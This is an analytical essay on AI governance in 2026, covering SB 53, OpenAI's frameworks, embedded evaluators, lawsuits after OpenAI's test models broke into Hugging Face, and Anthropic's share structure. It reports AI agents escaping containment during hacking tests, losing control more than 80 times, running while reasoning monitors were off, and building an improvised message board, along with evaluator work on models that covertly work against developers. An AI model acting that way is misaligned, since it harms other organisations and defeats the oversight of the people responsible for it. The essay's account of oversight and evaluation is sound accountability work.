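Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help cause serious harm through hacking. For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging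 safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that the framework required these safeguards for this model and that OpenAI lacked them. He would not have to show that the model had hurt anyone. He could also accuse OpenAI of making misleading statements about its compliance, but SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

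OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and its own experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

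The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who later signed Not For Private Gain's September report, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests, and explained what the rule meant only when it released the model. A court could settle the question, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have followed by December 2026.

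The complaint also raises the question of how OpenAI's guardians handled the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. If the release broke the framework, the SSC either missed the breach or accepted OpenAI's reading of its rules. The state could fine the company without finding out which, but California's attorney general could ask the OpenAI Foundation's directors at one of their twice-yearly meetings.

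### Whether the law encourages weaker promises

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking promises they largely chose themselves, which gives their lawyers a reason to advise promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies, at minimum, to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It now serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework the EU code requires. The Preparedness Framework remains as a voluntary policy.

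Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches the most dangerous level during development, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has adequate safeguards. The new framework mostly covers released models, and it covers models used only inside the company just "in some cases". The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to working with outsiders to test its models and safeguards, whereas under the new framework OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The Safety Advisory Group determines whether safeguards are sufficient under the Preparedness Framework, but its recommendations only inform that decision under the new one.

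The new framework is broader in one respect, because it covers harmful manipulation, such as using models to interfere in elections. Critics cited in Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* say OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it.

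The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead of February. OpenAI's new framework sorts hacking ability into three tiers but doesn't attach particular safeguards to any of them. OpenAI promises to take "appropriate" measures and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

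When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it answered the general worry by saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. On this account, the new framework restates the relevant parts for regulators. Some evidence suggests that the voluntary policy still matters. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote the Preparedness Framework. But it did this after the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the policy since April 2025, despite saying it would review the policy at least once a year, and that the policy still did not specify safeguards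 for the most dangerous models.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the second framework to avoid fines, since a company that has to satisfy two laws with different definitions might want a separate document anyway. Whatever the motive, OpenAI can now depart from its stricter policy with little risk of a penalty under SB 53, as long as it doesn't mislead the public. Legislators could limit this problem by specifying more of what a framework must contain, as the EU code does.

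OpenAI has at least undertaken to present the SSC with material changes to the new framework. These changes also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the company's EU compliance. The Irish directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, although they are not mission guardians.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had tested AI models for years, usually with limited access and on the developer's terms. In September 2026, as public concern about the Hugging Face break-in grew, Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside the two companies with access like an employee's.

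Anthropic announced in October that it would give such access to six METR staff. Anthropic would be able to require narrow redactions but not to veto METR's reports. METR had produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers had to take METR's word for that. An evaluator who knows that a company can suppress a review also has a reason to write a milder one.

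In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and correct training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

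OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information from their reports and to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but it also gives the company time to prepare its defence. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

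Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account is often most useful when no document backs it up.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access from early December and accept no payment from OpenAI, which had to approve each of them. They can ask for more access and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI has not released.

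Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

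The restriction on internal messages is probably the most serious. An evaluator who can read only the files she requests has to know what to ask for. An outsider would have been more likely to learn about the AI agents' improvised message board from a message by a puzzled engineer than from a safety report.

### Correcting Anthropic's August report

METR's work at Anthropic has already led to a public correction. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included a discussion of how much AI was speeding up its own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, developers and regulators have less time to notice dangers and respond, so Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this acceleration.

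Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public report with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

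The public statement was therefore arithmetically defensible but misleading about how close Anthropic was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. A second report the same day concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported the finding that day, and some politicians and campaigners called for new regulation.

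Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is a reasonable aim, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries METR. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

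The correction worked because METR saw both versions, could publish without Anthropic's consent, and had its own reputation to protect. But it also depended on Anthropic inviting METR in, and evaluators who want to be invited back may hesitate to report harsher findings. Outside evaluators at OpenAI are in much the same position.

### Getting the evidence to someone who can act

An evaluator cannot halt a launch or remove a guardian, so the effect of its report depends on who reads it. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the SSC, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. After six weeks of investigation, specialists could raise issues that the SSC's part-time members would not have thought to ask about.

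In the invented case, evaluators working under Transluce's terms who saw the biology result could show it to the SSC, which could order the three-month delay. They could not publish the result while the model was still internal, so if the committee did nothing, they would have to wait until the company released the model.

METR's summary of its redaction terms at Anthropic does not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could use their general right to information to ask the company for the full evidence, and could replace directors who had let a misleading report go out. Neither METR nor any official under SB 53 has such power.

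Facts from regulators and evaluators can also help people who would otherwise struggle to start a case. A shareholder could use a report like METR's to work out which company records to ask for before suing the directors. An attorney general who suspects that OpenAI's guardians have neglected their duties could use a breach of the company's safety framework as evidence and, unlike an ordinary reader of the published report, can demand the documents behind it.

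## July to November 2026: attorneys general investigate and sue OpenAI

For most of the first year after OpenAI's restructuring, outsiders could not tell whether the conditions set by the attorneys general were working. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, California sued both OpenAI's operating company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it.

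### The first year under the conditions

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had held a model back many other times. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter recalled no pushback from the company.

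So the committee has used its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. A week to rerun a test and three months to repair a dangerous model would each count as one delay. The committee dates from 2024, so both delays may have come before the conditions took effect. The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything burdensome.

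In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the conditions. It could confirm that OpenAI had met five, such as keeping its headquarters in California. It presumed compliance with eight more, the largest group, because nothing public suggested a breach, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is complying with them. It suspected that OpenAI was breaking three: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due.

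The suspicion about staff has the most support. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but it had no chief executive and no known employees to help the SSC oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant that the nonprofit has no part in overseeing safety.

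Taylor's answer also suggests a defence, which is that the SSC can question the safety specialists the company already employs instead of hiring its own. Most boards depend on employees for nearly everything they know. But in many listed companies the internal auditors report directly to a board committee, because a committee that hears about a department only from that department will miss whatever the department hides or hasn't noticed.

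Whether most directors are independent depends on the definition. If only managers count as non-independent, OpenAI complies easily, because Altman is the only manager on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from the agreement's first anniversary, points to business ties. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. These ties needn't corrupt safety decisions, but directors whose other investments gain from OpenAI's growth have one more reason to want it to grow fast.

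The attorneys general had given the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who was not on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing invites suspicion, since the Foundation had added two directors in July but also put both on the company's board. But the condition would have allowed the Foundation to choose someone with no interest in AI safety, and Christiano is a more demanding colleague than such a person would be. The deadline also seems to have helped, because the Foundation could easily have postponed acting on an open-ended promise.

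OpenAI's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October. It had not appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions, when the SSC had used its powers, and how OpenAI told the SSC about incidents. OpenAI could leave all of this out and still comply.

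### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Not For Private Gain reconstructed several earlier decisions from the company's own accounts. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company made a repair after another problem on 4 July and resumed testing its models' hacking abilities three days later. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

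The company didn't know about the break-in at once, so the SSC can't have either. The SSC could have known about the warnings in June and early July, but no public evidence shows whether it did. If nobody told the committee, either the company kept it uninformed or the committee had not insisted on hearing about such things. If it did know and let the tests continue, it made a serious misjudgement, or perhaps a reasonable judgement based on poor information. Its minutes might settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

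The committee may also have thought that the tests were outside its remit, since OpenAI was not releasing these models and it is unclear whether the committee's approval right covers testing. Kolter's two delays concerned models that were planned for release. A committee that checks launches well could still miss a danger that arises months before a launch.

After the incident, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. The committee suited this role because its members' duty on these matters is to the mission alone. But an investigation should also cover whether the committee itself did enough, which its members are badly placed to judge. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent one about how the AI agents had behaved. Neither report covered what the directors knew. On 28 August OpenAI restarted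 its largest training run, and it is unclear whether the SSC had to approve this.

### From inquiries to a lawsuit

States had begun to act against OpenAI before the break-in, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

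Later that month, 42 attorneys general opened a joint inquiry into user safety, data practices and child protection, the usual subjects of consumer protection law. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), New York served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on 12 June, covering advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and OpenAI's AI models and internal policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". It had good reason to want the inquiry over quickly, because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before, at a valuation of $852 billion.

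Within two weeks of the July break-in, fifteen attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, wrote to Altman to demand an explanation. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes the signatories as Republicans. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

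On 2 November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after approving its restructuring. Attorney General Kathy Jennings could use what she learns in a case about the charity as well as one about consumers.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. Attorney General Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He wants the court to make OpenAI remove the danger, change its practices and pay penalties. Boone (2026) reports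 in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give him the details. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

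OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta did also get into other organisations' systems, which might persuade a judge that the problem is hard to avoid. But that doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people about how well it was controlling its tests.

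Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have prepared a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, also names the OpenAI Foundation, but not Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs have to show that the conduct cost them money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties.

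The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still publicising his case in a newsletter on 22 November. No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

### Consumer law instead of charity law

The cover page of California's complaint cites two laws, the state's unfair competition law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the cover page nor the introduction mentions charity law or the memorandum that Bonta and OpenAI signed in October 2025. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two claims. Bonta therefore does not appear to have accused the Foundation of breaching its charitable trust or OpenAI of breaking the restructuring conditions. He might still bring in charity law or SB 53, because an unfair competition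 claim can rest on the breach of another law.

| Legal route | What the state must prove | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition (in the complaint) | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Changed practices, repayment, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance (in the complaint) | OpenAI knowingly helped to create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Removal of the danger, or money to pay for removing it |
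| Breach of charitable trust | The Foundation's directors were disloyal or careless, or abandoned its purpose | Removal of directors, repayment to the charity, changed practices |
| Breach of the memorandum | OpenAI broke a particular promise | Performance of the promise |

Unfair competition is probably the easiest of these to prove. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests constantly, and the monitors were off, Bonta can argue that people were likely to be deceived, without having to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive them. OpenAI could reply that it was describing its general approach or the products it sells, and never promised that every experiment would go well.

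The penalties depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each Californian who saw a misleading statement counts as one violation, and a million people saw one, the maximum is $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than either penalty.

OpenAI also has a reasonable answer to Bonta's complaint that it deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. Testers sometimes have to do this to find out what a model can do, much as a carmaker has to crash cars. The more important question is whether OpenAI had contained the test securely enough. If a court made such tests too expensive or risky, OpenAI might run fewer of them and know less about the models it sells.

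Nuisance law first dealt with problems such as blocked roads and foul water. Californian cities and counties later used it to sue three companies over lead paint, and won a $305 million settlement in 2019 after nearly twenty years in court. Bonta argues that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet is exposed to OpenAI's experiments, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. OpenAI can answer that its models broke into particular organisations' systems, not something the public shares. Barmann notes that the state also fears for power grids and hospitals, but OpenAI's models have not caused a disaster of that kind. A judge can act before such a disaster happens, but would first have to decide how likely it is.

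A lawsuit under charity law would target the guardians more directly. Delaware's supreme court has held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. A judge could remove directors who had neglected this duty, whereas neither of the laws Bonta chose is designed for removing directors. But Bonta would have to prove what the directors knew and why they failed to act, and he does not yet seem to have the documents to do so. Directors who had asked sensible questions and received false assurances from staff would probably win.

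The memorandum would be harder to use than it looks. The mission-only rule, as the California Attorney General's Office (2025) wrote it, applies to the company's board. If engineers decided on their own to resume the tests in July, the directors never considered the question and so didn't break the rule. The promise of staff and resources is similarly weak, because the company has to provide them only when the Foundation asks. Guardians who never ask for investigators can't easily accuse the company of withholding them.

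Bonta's choice makes sense for a prosecutor who wants to win, but it means his case is mostly about whether OpenAI was unsafe or deceptive, and much less about whether its guardians did their job. He could win on both claims and leave the SSC as it was. After a year in which the conditions were supposed to protect the public, he has relied on laws he could have used against any company in California. But the memorandum still preserves his powers under charity law, and he could ask to add claims if the evidence supports them.

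### Why it matters that the Foundation is a defendant

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company, whose staff trained and tested the models, though he could have sued only the company. He calls both "OpenAI", so the accusation in the introduction that "OpenAI" ignored or missed warnings could refer to the engineers, the company's directors or the SSC.

The Foundation has a plausible defence. Courts treat a parent organisation and the company it controls as separate, and the parent is not responsible for what the company does just because it chooses the company's directors. Bonta will probably have to show that the Foundation took part in the decisions about testing, or at least had enough responsibility for them to share the blame.

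But the Foundation will have to be careful how it argues this. If it says the SSC had nothing to do with testing, it helps anyone who later accuses its directors of neglecting the one subject they had kept real control over. Saying that the committee supervised the tests closely would make it harder to blame only the company. Its safest position is that the committee supervised as well as anyone could and the staff let it down, but it would need documents to prove that.

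As a defendant, the Foundation also has to hand over relevant evidence. Musk's suit exposed what OpenAI's leaders had written years earlier, and California's suit could expose what the SSC heard in June and July 2026, how it used its approval right, and whether it ever asked for staff. Some of this may remain sealed, and most of it would stay private if the case settled early.

A judge's order would be more useful if it bound the Foundation as well as the company. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, and its committee, the SSC, can halt a release. A judge could require the SSC to review the most dangerous tests before they begin. But a judge might be reluctant to redesign a charity's committee in a consumer case, and Bonta would have to explain how the remedy followed from the violation.

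Fines are a less attractive way to punish the Foundation, because they would take away charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September, according to Not For Private Gain, and that money is meant to benefit humanity. Fining only the company would still reduce the Foundation's assets, though by less. If the Foundation still owns about a quarter of the company, a $1 billion fine would lower the value of its stake by roughly $250 million.

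### How much the attorneys general can do

Unlike whistleblowers and most journalists, attorneys general can demand documents. Yet if Bonta's account is right, OpenAI gave him very little. He can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, and now that he has sued, a judge can also penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, but both take time. Bonta's complaint also raises doubts about the regular meetings that the memorandum gave his office, whose timing and content are not public. He writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control more than 80 times, which suggests that he had not learned of most of these incidents at earlier meetings. However, OpenAI itself may not have known the number until it reviewed its records after July.

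The suit came just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is quick for such a complicated case, but the company had restarted training long before then. Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction, so OpenAI can keep testing new models while the case goes on, possibly for years. OpenAI announced some of its improvements before anyone sued over the incident, which suggests that embarrassment and the threat of legal action led to changes sooner than the courts could have.

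An attorney general would have even more trouble with the hypothetical case, in which directors release a model over their safety staff's objections. The objections would probably reach the attorney general only after the launch. Even then, the state would have a deception claim only if the company had made a misleading statement about how it decides what to release.

The complaint's first page lists eight of Bonta's lawyers. OpenAI can hire many more, and its staff understand the systems far better than the state's lawyers do. Bonta can get some technical help from published work such as METR's, and the other officials now investigating OpenAI may share what they learn. His office will still struggle to examine more than a few incidents in detail, which is one reason it wants OpenAI to explain all 80.

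Political conditions have favoured action so far. Both Republican and Democratic attorneys general pursued OpenAI in 2026, and a break-in by an AI system is easy to explain to voters. Bonta announced his investigation before California's November election and sued thirteen days after it, so the suit can't have been a bid for votes in that election. But publicity may determine which problems officials take up, as in the Hershey case. The SSC's lack of staff was public knowledge before the break-in, and no attorney general sued over it.

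California also wants to keep OpenAI. In 2025 Bonta made the company promise to stay in the state, and even his complaint praises AI's potential for medicine and economic growth. Delaware also has reason to be cautious, because it earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Neither state has to choose between keeping OpenAI and making it safer, as long as OpenAI can accept the remedy. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI has already asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls, so a settlement on those terms would be fairly easy to reach. Bonta would find it much harder to demand that OpenAI stop training its most capable models until it can show how it would contain them.

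## October and November 2026: Anthropic's listing and what its shareholders can do

No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general have much less power over it than over OpenAI. But anyone with about $90 can now become a shareholder. Anthropic's public shares give buyers a claim on future profits and very little control, but American law gives shareholders more ways to challenge a company's leaders than the rest of the public has. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The public offering was the biggest on record, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The company had sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

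### Five kinds of shares

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve special voting power for the founders. Palantir is a data company whose three founders can keep just under half the votes while owning far less of the stock. Anthropic described its own founders' voting power in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

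| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
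| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

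Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder left and the other six split three against three, Class A shareholders would decide the outcome. Class F disappears once the number of founders at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days.

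After that, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Class A shareholders will then elect the directors the Trust does not choose, but can replace only some of them in any one year.

### Who can overrule the Trust

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing most directors (four of seven seats in October 2026) | The trustees |
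| Electing the other directors (three of seven) | Class F and Class A together, so in practice the founders |
| Most shareholder proposals | Class F and Class A together, so in practice the founders |
| Changing or ending the Trust's power against the trustees' wishes | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |

In early October, loops listed three directors whom the Trust had elected: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred stockholders had elected.

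The last row of the table matters most, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Mowshowitz lists it among his main conclusions from the filing, and the prospectus's cover page is consistent with it. The cover page confirms that the founders have a majority on general matters and that employees have their own class, but it does not list the "limited matters" on which employees vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections, and a vote on weakening the Trust would fit that description.

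Delaware law also makes it unlikely that the founders could do this through an ordinary charter amendment. A company's board has to propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and directors chosen by the Trust would probably refuse. An override that works against the trustees' wishes therefore has to bypass the board. The pre-listing certificate allowed the Trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent, so any override is probably in the agreement that governs the Trust.

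If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed whom the trustees have to worry about. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. A fund that wants faster launches would now have to persuade the founders and the staff. But the founders run the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

The employees would then have the deciding vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in November 2023 to be heard. The trustees might, for example, replace two directors to hold back a new model that the founders consider safe. The staff know the model better than any judge or fund manager, and some of them take its dangers very seriously. But they also own shares and work for the founders, who hired many of them. How well they would protect the Trust depends partly on how large a majority an override needs and whether staff could vote against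 their bosses in secret.

### Voting, proposing and selling

Class A shareholders can vote on the directors the Trust does not choose, and on proposals from the board and other shareholders. In the filing, Anthropic warns them that they generally can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

She can also make a proposal. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, she needed to have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Under that rule, someone who bought at the listing could first make a proposal in November 2027. She might ask the company to report every occasion on which the trustees requested information and did not get it. If the founders' company opposed her and every Class A share supported her, she would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Even a winning proposal is usually only advice to the board. The founders and trustees might still pay attention to a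 large protest vote, as directors of other founder-controlled companies sometimes do.

Class A shareholders get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen the special rights of their class. This vote protects their investment but not the mission.

Shareholders who sell their shares put pressure on a company that needs to raise money. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. According to Mowshowitz, it already had $131 billion and had promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power. The company can therefore ignore a falling share price for a while, but not indefinitely. A low price also makes it harder to attract researchers who expect much of their pay in stock.

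The share price is a poor guide to what investors think of the Trust. It fell 20% between the opening trade and the close on the second day, but that doesn't show whether investors wanted stronger or weaker guardians. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years asking investors for patience while it uses up billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience are more likely to object to a delayed launch than to a hasty one.

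Some investors have leverage that doesn't depend on votes. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing and had agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions were met. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. If either company disliked the trustees' caution, it could offer Anthropic worse terms in the next contract.

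### What the listing reveals

Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts and quarterly reports. It also has to announce any director's arrival or departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, Anthropic must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. No such rule applied to OpenAI when its directors left in November 2023. If Anthropic's trustees dismissed a director, the public would learn of it within days, but might not learn why. These rules do not cover the resignation of a trustee.

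A shareholder with even one share can ask to inspect the company's records, but Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. She must now describe her purpose and the records she wants in some detail, and she will usually get only formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. To get anything else, she generally has to show a compelling need and offer clear and convincing evidence that she needs those particular records.

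In the invented case, she could hope to see the minutes and slides from the meeting at which the directors approved the release. She probably could not see messages in which engineers discussed the failed biology test. If managers had left the test out of the slides, she would notice the omission only if she had already learned of the test from a whistleblower or an evaluator such as METR.

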